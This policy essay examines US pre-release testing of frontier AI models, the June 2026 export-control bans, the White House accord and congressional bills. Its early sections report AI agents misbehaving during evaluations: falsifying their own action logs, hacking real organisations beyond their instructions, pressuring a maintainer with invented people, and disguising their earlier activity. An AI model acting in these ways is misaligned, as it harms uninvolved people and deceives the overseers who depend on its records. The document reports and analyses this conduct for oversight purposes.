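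The attack was also pointless. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to produce the correct answers, but they didn't submit them because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never built that check. Agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

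Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR had to rely on AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable", for much of the reading, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published report. METR also admitted that it had made some editorial judgements to help keep companies willing to invite investigators. It stood by its conclusions, though its main findings are probably more reliable than its exact percentages.

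OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype the company never intended to release. This is somewhat reassuring for customers, but it supports the argument that governments should know about models before release, or even when no release is planned.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself (AI Incident Database), which makes it hard to believe that such incidents were a publicity stunt, as some commentators wondered, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The industry analyst Patrick Moorhead also expected developers to lose business because of the incidents, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

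OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. An outside firm, Irregular, had supplied the test environments. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

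Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after identifying the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it identified the target as real.

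In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, but it changed its mind after a longer investigation. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, and concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

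Most of this is Anthropic's own account. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing, so they could not independently confirm it. But the account is unflattering, and Anthropic admitted that its tests before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

AISI's incident is better evidence about Mythos 5, because AISI was running the model itself. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

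Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. Such actions occurred in 9 of its 43 runs, 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs, and none of the 44 runs with other models. These figures probably exaggerate the difference between the two models, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI deliberately gave the agents in its test internet access, and no model escaped from anything. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. AISI could not establish when an agent understood that its actions were real. Still, some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

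AISI's test also showed that Anthropic's model could behave worse than the company's own four incidents suggested. Anthropic reported that in those incidents Claude never tried to work with other agents or hide what it had done. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier public activity to look harmless when someone challenged it, and one agent left messages offering to collaborate with others. Anthropic had not yet examined AISI's records when it published its assessment.

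Much less is public about Meta's case. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which relied on anonymous sources, reports that Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Osmonbekov and promised a full account. In a letter on 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Meta when it had noticed the attack, what instructions the model had received and whether anyone had been watching (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Irregular supplied this test too and again left internet access open by mistake, so Anthropic's and Meta's cases are partly evidence about one contractor's precautions.

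How often models behave this way depends heavily on the conditions. Anthropic's first search found a break-in in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorised actions in one run in 12. AISI included failed attempts, whereas Anthropic looked for actual break-ins. AISI's agents also had open internet access and a very hard task. Neither figure measures how often a model would attack someone in ordinary use, where the developers' safeguards would be on and few people ask for a cyberattack.

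Commenting on AISI's incident, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technical chief, said that detecting such behaviour afterwards would not be enough and that AI needs oversight in real time (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). The agents caused trouble without an elaborate plan, by persistently pursuing a narrow goal without taking enough account of whose computers they were using.

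Independent evidence therefore supports the warning that models can exceed their instructions and harm strangers, and METR has shown that hundreds of them can do it together. The evidence does not show that models have long-term goals of their own. Amodei's fear of a swarm that takes over the internet goes well beyond anything that happened in July.

### Automated research

If models could do AI research without people, developers might improve them faster than anyone could test them. METR has examined this danger more closely than most outsiders, and its findings are less alarming than those on hacking. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure.

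METR judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR had too few hard tasks to find the limit of the model's ability, and Anthropic supplied some of the evidence behind the judgement. The result is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in exploiting flaws, since a model can improve faster at hacking than at research.

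In November METR reviewed Anthropic's account of this risk, this time with extensive access to unpublished data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic had been slightly too relaxed, when its critics would expect the opposite. The warning about automated research is a reasonable forecast, but METR did not find that the danger had arrived.

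### Biological weapons

The best outside evidence on biology is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In a real laboratory, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble the work of constructing a virus. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. The trial found no significant difference between the groups in its main outcome, which was whether participants completed the core set of tasks.

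Four people succeeded with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modest harm, no effect and a large benefit.

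The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people succeeded in either group that a trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI had more than tripled the completion rate.

The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who might benefit more because they can tell when a model is wrong, and about current models, because the ones it tested came out before Mythos Preview. AISI's hacking results changed completely over a similar period. Novices' laboratory work may improve more slowly, because they still need steady hands and practice, but the 2025 result may no longer hold.

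In its latest judgement, in November 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns weapons that are not novel. The judgement on Mythos 5.2 is fairly restrained, but that doesn't prove much about Anthropic's motives. A company that wanted only to frighten officials could have announced that the model had crossed the higher threshold, but crossing it might also have meant costlier safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

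The public evidence from outside the companies therefore supports the warnings about biology much less than those about hacking. Developers may still be right to add safeguards while the risk is uncertain, because a mistake could kill a great many people. But a developer that tells a government its model *would* let a novice build a biological weapon is claiming more than Hong and colleagues found. A larger trial with 2026 models, and with some trained biologists among the participants, would do more to settle the question than another assessment by a developer of its own model.

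## How pre-release access works in the United States

American developers give the government early access to their models in two ways, both formally voluntary. The first is through agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre, which date back to 2024 and cover several kinds of danger. The second, added by Executive Order 14409, is a separate review by the security agencies, only for models that are unusually good at hacking. In September 2026 six companies also promised to hire outside auditors, but that promise concerns the companies' own precautions and gives government testers no access.

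### Agreements with the testing centre

Five developers have agreements with the centre. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The 2024 agreements are memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). A developer that withheld a model would therefore break its agreement but not the law, and the centre could not use the memorandum to stop a release.

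In return for access, the developer gets advice, which it can ignore. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that the centre intended to suggest safety improvements to both companies and to work on its recommendations with its British counterpart.

The centre has since renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST, the centre's parent agency, described the 2024 agreements as "AI safety research" when it announced them, but described those of May 2026 as "national security testing".

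The tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says that developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This is a valuable concession, but the word "may" suggests that developers decide whether to make it.

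Much less is publicly known about the confidentiality terms. Developers presumably insist on strict ones, because a model without safeguards is a trade secret and could be used as a weapon. The centre is freer to publish its results on open-weight Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's.

In spring 2026, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was the centre's director for only four days before the administration reportedly pushed him out. Chris Fall replaced him. Whatever the reason, Anthropic did not have enough influence to keep a former employee in charge of the office that tests its models.

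### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, less than two weeks after declining to sign a very similar draft. Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive difference, which is that the final order gives the government up to 30 days of early access instead of the draft's 90.

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for comparing models' hacking ability, and to design a voluntary framework for early access. The agencies also had to set the benchmark threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

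Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold. It also means a developer may not know whether its model is covered until the government says so. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the key decision after consulting other officials. Read literally, the text lets the director set the threshold, but says only that developers can work with "the Federal Government" to find out whether their models qualify. The distinction probably matters little in practice, because whoever sets a secret threshold largely decides which models are above it.

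Whether a model is covered depends only on its hacking ability. A model that could help someone design a dangerous virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered, and government testers would see it before release only under an agreement with the centre. The definition also excludes loss of control and automated research, two of the other dangers for which Dario Amodei wants mandatory tests.

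Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the trusted partners that will receive it early. The government presumably has to run its classified benchmark on a model to learn whether it is covered, so it needs some access before the 30 days begin. The order doesn't specify whether this earlier testing counts towards the 30 days.

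The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirement on use could be the most important, because the NSA might want to use a new model for hacking as well as test it. The order leaves the details to the agencies and creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If an agency kept a model for 40 days or let it leak, the developer would have to sue under a contract or a different law.

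Section 3 ends with a statement that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can refuse to take part and still release its model. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the government had gained no authority to approve or block a launch.

But this disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Those powers include export controls, which the administration used later that month to force Anthropic's best models off the market.

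### When the 30 days begin

The order provides for government access to a model "up to" 30 days, as a maximum, before its release to trusted partners, who may receive it long before the public. Many reports instead say that the government gets a model 30 days before the public does. For example, SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) said companies would give access "at least 30 days before they hit the public sphere".

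Suppose a developer wants to give a new model to trusted partners on 15 April and to everyone else on 1 June. If it accepts every invitation in the order, the process might go as follows (all dates are invented).

| Date | What happens | What the order says about the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | The developer asks whether its unfinished model will be covered | It can ask while the model is under development |
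| 10 March | Officials tell the developer that the model is above the threshold | Nothing |
| 16 March | The government's access begins | No more than 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Early April | The developer and officials choose the trusted partners | Nothing |
| 15 April | Trusted partners get the model and start looking for flaws in their software | The developer chooses the date |
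| 1 June | The developer releases the model to the public | Nothing |

The government would get this model 77 days before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, the government's access would begin on 2 May, 17 days after the trusted partners received the model. Officials would then have to help choose the partners before they had tested the model.

The 90-day draft would have changed the schedule much more. Access could have begun on 15 January, a month before the developer in this example asked whether its model was covered. The developer would have had to hand over a less finished model or delay giving it to the partners.

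The order doesn't cover what happens if a developer skips the trusted partners and releases a model straight to the public. The agencies may have settled this in the framework they completed in August, and they may also have changed the starting point. If they did, the press reports could be right about the framework even though they are wrong about the order.

### Which agency does what

The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly in charge of the benchmark and the framework. Other offices advise them.

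| Body | Its usual work | Its part in the order |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Signals intelligence, within the Pentagon | Helps build the benchmark and framework; its director sets the threshold |
| CISA | Protecting civilian government networks and critical infrastructure | Helps build the benchmark and framework; orders civilian agencies to improve their defences; helps defenders get AI tools |
| Treasury | Public finance and financial policy | Helps build the benchmark and framework; sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws |
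| National Cyber Director | Advising the president on cybersecurity | Advises on the benchmark, the threshold, the framework and the clearinghouse |
| The testing centre (called CAISI in June 2026) | Testing AI models for the Commerce Department | The order doesn't name it, but its parent agency, NIST, advises on the benchmark and framework |

The centre has tested developers' models for longer than any other part of the US government, but the order gives it no job of its own. The Commerce Department isn't among the bodies the NSA director must consult about the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine still expects the centre to have a meaningful role because so much of the government's technical expertise is there. The agencies may also build on its existing tests. That would be sensible, because a developer might otherwise have to support two sets of government hacking tests on the same model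 in the same month.

CISA's work starts after the testing ends. The order directs CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure obtain AI security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. These organisations have few security staff and were unlikely to be among the large companies that Anthropic first chose for access to Claude Mythos Preview.

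The Treasury's clearinghouse handles the flaws that the trusted partners find. If twenty companies use the same model to search the same widely used program, its maintainers could receive twenty reports of the same flaw, along with false alarms. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the searches, check the flaws and decide which ones need fixing first. Participation is also voluntary. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up the clearinghouse, half the time it allowed for the framework. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the clearinghouse is similar to Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

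### The framework of August 2026

A White House official said the agencies had completed the framework by the deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But on 4 August, the day the news appeared, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that company representatives had come to Washington to review the current draft. The government had probably finished its own version and was still discussing it with the companies.

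In June, Davis Wright Tremaine had listed questions that the order left open, including how officials would define a covered model, choose trusted partners, and protect a developer's secrets. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for a national framework with "defined criteria, timelines" and a process that allowed quick deployment. The White House's framework may contain all of this, but officials have shown it only to selected companies.

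### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page set of promises. Its official title is "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Some reports, including Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

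Mascellino reported that Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft has a testing agreement with the centre but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it, but NIST named neither when it announced the testing agreements in 2024 and May 2026. Signing the accord therefore doesn't mean that government testers see a company's models early.

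The accord calls for companies to control their models throughout training and use, including by making sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Three of the six companies had recently disclosed such failures. An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board would then check that the controls worked. The accord includes the committee partly because executives don't always listen to their staff. On the day of the signing, Duball noted, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

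Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. He argued that AI companies should police themselves because it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models". It is hard, but the US government's testing centre does it regularly. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the promises into law. In August, David Sacks had warned that voluntary standards would become law.

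On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a task force on AI policy chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

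The SI Force's charter, adopted on 15 October 2026, gave it until 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science and technology council, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. Sacks, a prominent critic of Anthropic's warnings, co-chairs the council and so may help write the government's assessment of the dangers.

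*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how members of the SI Force have divided up the work. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Anthropic, which the defence department blacklisted, would report its failures through this system. The SI Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

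The accord set no dates. The SI Force and the six companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, and the White House published them on X that evening. The table matches these dates to the original promises, using the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Promise in the accord | What the companies agreed in December | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
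| Controls on models during training and use | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check the controls | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Oversight by an independent board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

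These dates make the accord more useful, because outsiders can ask each company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor. They will find it harder to learn whether the audit is good. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) observed that companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and don't have to publish the findings. The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

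The deadlines are also in an odd order. A company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. This could work well if auditors help make the standards stricter, but it could also let a company write standards it already meets, with an auditor it chose itself.

Anthropic may find the auditor's deadline easy to meet, because Amodei had already promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The accord requires less than that, since an auditor could satisfy it by checking that a company's controls work as intended, without assessing how dangerous the model would be if they failed.

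## How voluntary and how accountable the American system is

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order stating that it created no licensing requirement, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back most of its GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request. Testing before release is still formally voluntary in the United States, but these two cases convinced many analysts that a developer can no longer release a frontier model against the government's wishes.

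### The interventions of June 2026

The Anthropic models were Claude Fable 5, which the company had launched for general use on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted counterpart for approved users. On the evening of 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for "any foreign national", in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The order came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of sensitive technology. The bureau's power extends to foreigners inside the United States because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with them as an export.

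Anthropic said it had to "abruptly disable" both models for all customers to be sure it complied. Transformer thought officials had known this would happen and had used export controls to block the model for Americans too.

The stated reason was security. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Amazon had reportedly told officials about a jailbreak that might let unapproved users reach Fable's hacking abilities, which apparently alarmed them. But the official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. That condition was outside Anthropic's control, even though the company could fix a jailbreak.

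The models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The government had first worked with Anthropic to strengthen security, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

OpenAI's case was milder. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said it did this at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI made the model generally available the next day, 13 days after the preview.

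Neither decision could have followed the procedure in Executive Order 14409, because the classified benchmark was not due until August.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The government's request to OpenAI came two weeks after its action involving Anthropic, which until then could have seemed singled out. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the request as evidence that this was becoming policy for the whole industry. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the result "de facto involuntary licensing" and complained that nobody knew what a company had to do to win approval, and that the administration didn't seem to know either.

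In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress makes the fullest case that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He argues that the government now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to the government's request only after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and Conner thinks every other developer will have drawn the same lesson.

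The administration's formal answer is the order's disclaimer. Officials presented the Anthropic ban as a temporary response to a particular danger. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that allies of the administration denied that the company's feud with the Pentagon played a part. On this account, the Commerce Department used an older power that the order did not change, and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to a request.

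That answer is legally sound but not very reassuring. No law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so "licensing" describes the effect of the government's conduct rather than a legal requirement. The best evidence of that effect is the case of Anthropic, which reportedly refused to pause and had its models banned within days. This is only one case, and the jailbreak might have led to the same ban without a request to pause, but a developer deciding whether to refuse the next request has no better precedent.

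An ordinary licensing system would also protect the applicant, usually through published criteria, a deadline for the decision and some way to appeal. American developers could be refused without any of these protections. Export controls are especially hard to contest because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company could still argue that an order violated the Constitution. Transformer called the arrangement "the worst version" of licensing because the government had acted after the launch and without any agreed threshold.

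The Brennan Center points out that testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is, and that nobody knows what happens if they still disagree when the order's 30-day limit expires. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, but it would know that the government might retaliate.

### The case for a power to stop a release

Many of these critics still want the government to have some power. Transformer argued that private companies should not decide which risks society must bear, and that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. The Center for American Progress conceded that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar. It wants Congress to consider a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to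 overrule the president.

A purely voluntary system fails in the case that matters most, when officials think a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. If Fable's safeguards really had a flaw that foreign hackers could exploit, waiting for Anthropic to agree could have harmed people who had no say in the decision. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, so its dispute with the administration can't be about whether that power should exist.

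The June ban is a poor model for that power, though, because outsiders can't tell whether the danger justified it. The government has not published findings on whether the jailbreak worked, how much it helped an attacker, or what changed by 1 July.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

The White House decided not to publish its August framework, which left researchers, other companies and American allies guessing at its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that the companies shown the framework had sent back edits to a draft, but that officials didn't let them scan or photograph the version presented in August. That version had no process for reporting incidents to the public, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face weeks before.

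Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". If this is right, the framework differs from the order, which bases coverage on hacking ability alone. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons, and "closed-source" excludes models that anyone can download. That exclusion may not last, since Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in the Daily Signal the next day that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

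Theresa Payton, a chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model in the "penalty box". Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) describes similar criticism from Democratic senators on the day of the August meeting.

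The need to stop developers from gaming the benchmark doesn't justify keeping the rest of the framework secret. It wouldn't help anyone cheat if the government published who makes each decision, how long it may take, how a company becomes a trusted partner and how a developer can object.

The secrecy also affects other governments. Outsiders cannot determine whether the framework stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The answer matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on American companies for most of the best models it tests.

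### The testing centre loses its voice

Until 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, was the most open part of the American system. It published evaluations of Chinese models, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was tightening control over the centre, and other officials soon heard that it had orders to stop publishing its findings.

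In a letter on 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to let the centre publish as much as possible. Budd supported the NSA's new role. He argued that open results help other researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese products. Suppressing those evaluations would be the hardest to justify, because the models are already public.

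Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information on 12 October, said that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official cited coordination problems.

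The Associated Press reported in November that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' summary. PBS News' version of the report, *AP sources* (2026), added that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

The White House has a legitimate interest in hearing quickly what the testers find, and several agencies now share the work, so closer coordination might improve the tests. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result. But an informal reporting line leaves no clear record of who asked for what, and the administration is friendly with some developers and hostile to others. A tester could feel pressure to play down a problem in one company's model or exaggerate a problem in another's. When the centre still published its methods and scores,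 outside researchers could at least have noticed if something looked wrong.

### The NSA as setter and marker of the test

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, on its reading of the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the authority to catch the mistake. A similar weakness is that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

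The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess models independently. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and experience with AI and hacking, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers. The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

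This would make the assessments more independent of the industry but not of the Pentagon, which funds several of these centres, includes the NSA and has spent much of the year fighting Anthropic. The second proposal is probably stronger, because published criteria would help outsiders judge whether a partner deserved early access, whoever ran the tests. Neither change would have prevented the ban on Fable, because the Commerce Department acted without using the benchmark.

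The federation's plan would also help with a staff shortage. The Brennan Center reports that the administration has cut CISA's workforce by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. The center also thinks the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead. Three agencies officially share the job, but the NSA may be the only one with enough skilled people to do it, and its own leadership went through a political purge in 2025.

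### Capture in the other direction

Capture can also happen in reverse, when officials use the state's power to gain control of companies. Economists call it "rent extraction" when officials threaten an industry with costly measures and then spare the firms that please them. A secret, discretionary system is well suited to this because outsiders cannot compare how officials treat similar companies.

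Four days before the Anthropic ban, J. Benton Heath argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that the order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and the courts. The Center for American Progress describes how a president could use such discretion to secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or to delay one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and there is no evidence that either has happened.

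However, the government can pressure a company without a licensing law, because it can impose large losses by letter. In May Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. If the two banned models would have brought in a tenth of that, which is a guess, the 19-day ban cost the company roughly $245 million, more than the most its Pentagon agreement could have paid over two years.

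It is harder to tell whether the administration used the ban to punish Anthropic. The timing is suspicious because the two sides were already in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. But two weeks later the administration also delayed a model from OpenAI, with which it was on much better terms, so a grudge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The difference in treatment could reflect a bias against Anthropic or, more simply, the fact that OpenAI agreed when officials asked.

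The industry also still influences the government. According to the Brennan Center, David Sacks reportedly helped persuade Trump not to sign the first draft of the order, then dropped his opposition once the review period was shortened. Some developers made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions. Companies also edited the draft framework. Large developers can therefore help write the rules in a way that small ones can't, though both may fear the people who apply them.

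Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting developers to need Washington's permission. When something close to that happened in June, Anthropic was the first company harmed. This doesn't refute his accusation, since a company can misjudge the effects of what it asks for, but it suggests that a government with enough power to keep out a company's rivals can also shut down the company itself.

### What Congress might put in its place

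Bills introduced in 2026 differ mainly in whether they give the government information about a model or power over it. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the NSA access at least 21 days before release, but they would not need its approval or have to fix what it found. If the NSA found something alarming, it would have to persuade the developer to act or use another power, such as export controls. The bill would therefore not resolve what went wrong in June.

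The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act focuses on automated research, which the order does not cover. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would have the Commerce Department's testing centre track how far AI systems can develop their successors, and would require federal pre-release tests to measure that ability directly. Testers could also ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI does without human review. A separate House bill, introduced on 25 June, would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

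The FRONTIER Act goes furthest. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). An earlier framework relied entirely on private audits and gave no agency a veto over a release, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The July bill includes a power to suspend models.

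| | Who tests | Who can block a release | What courts can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | The Commerce Department, through export controls | Little beyond constitutional claims |
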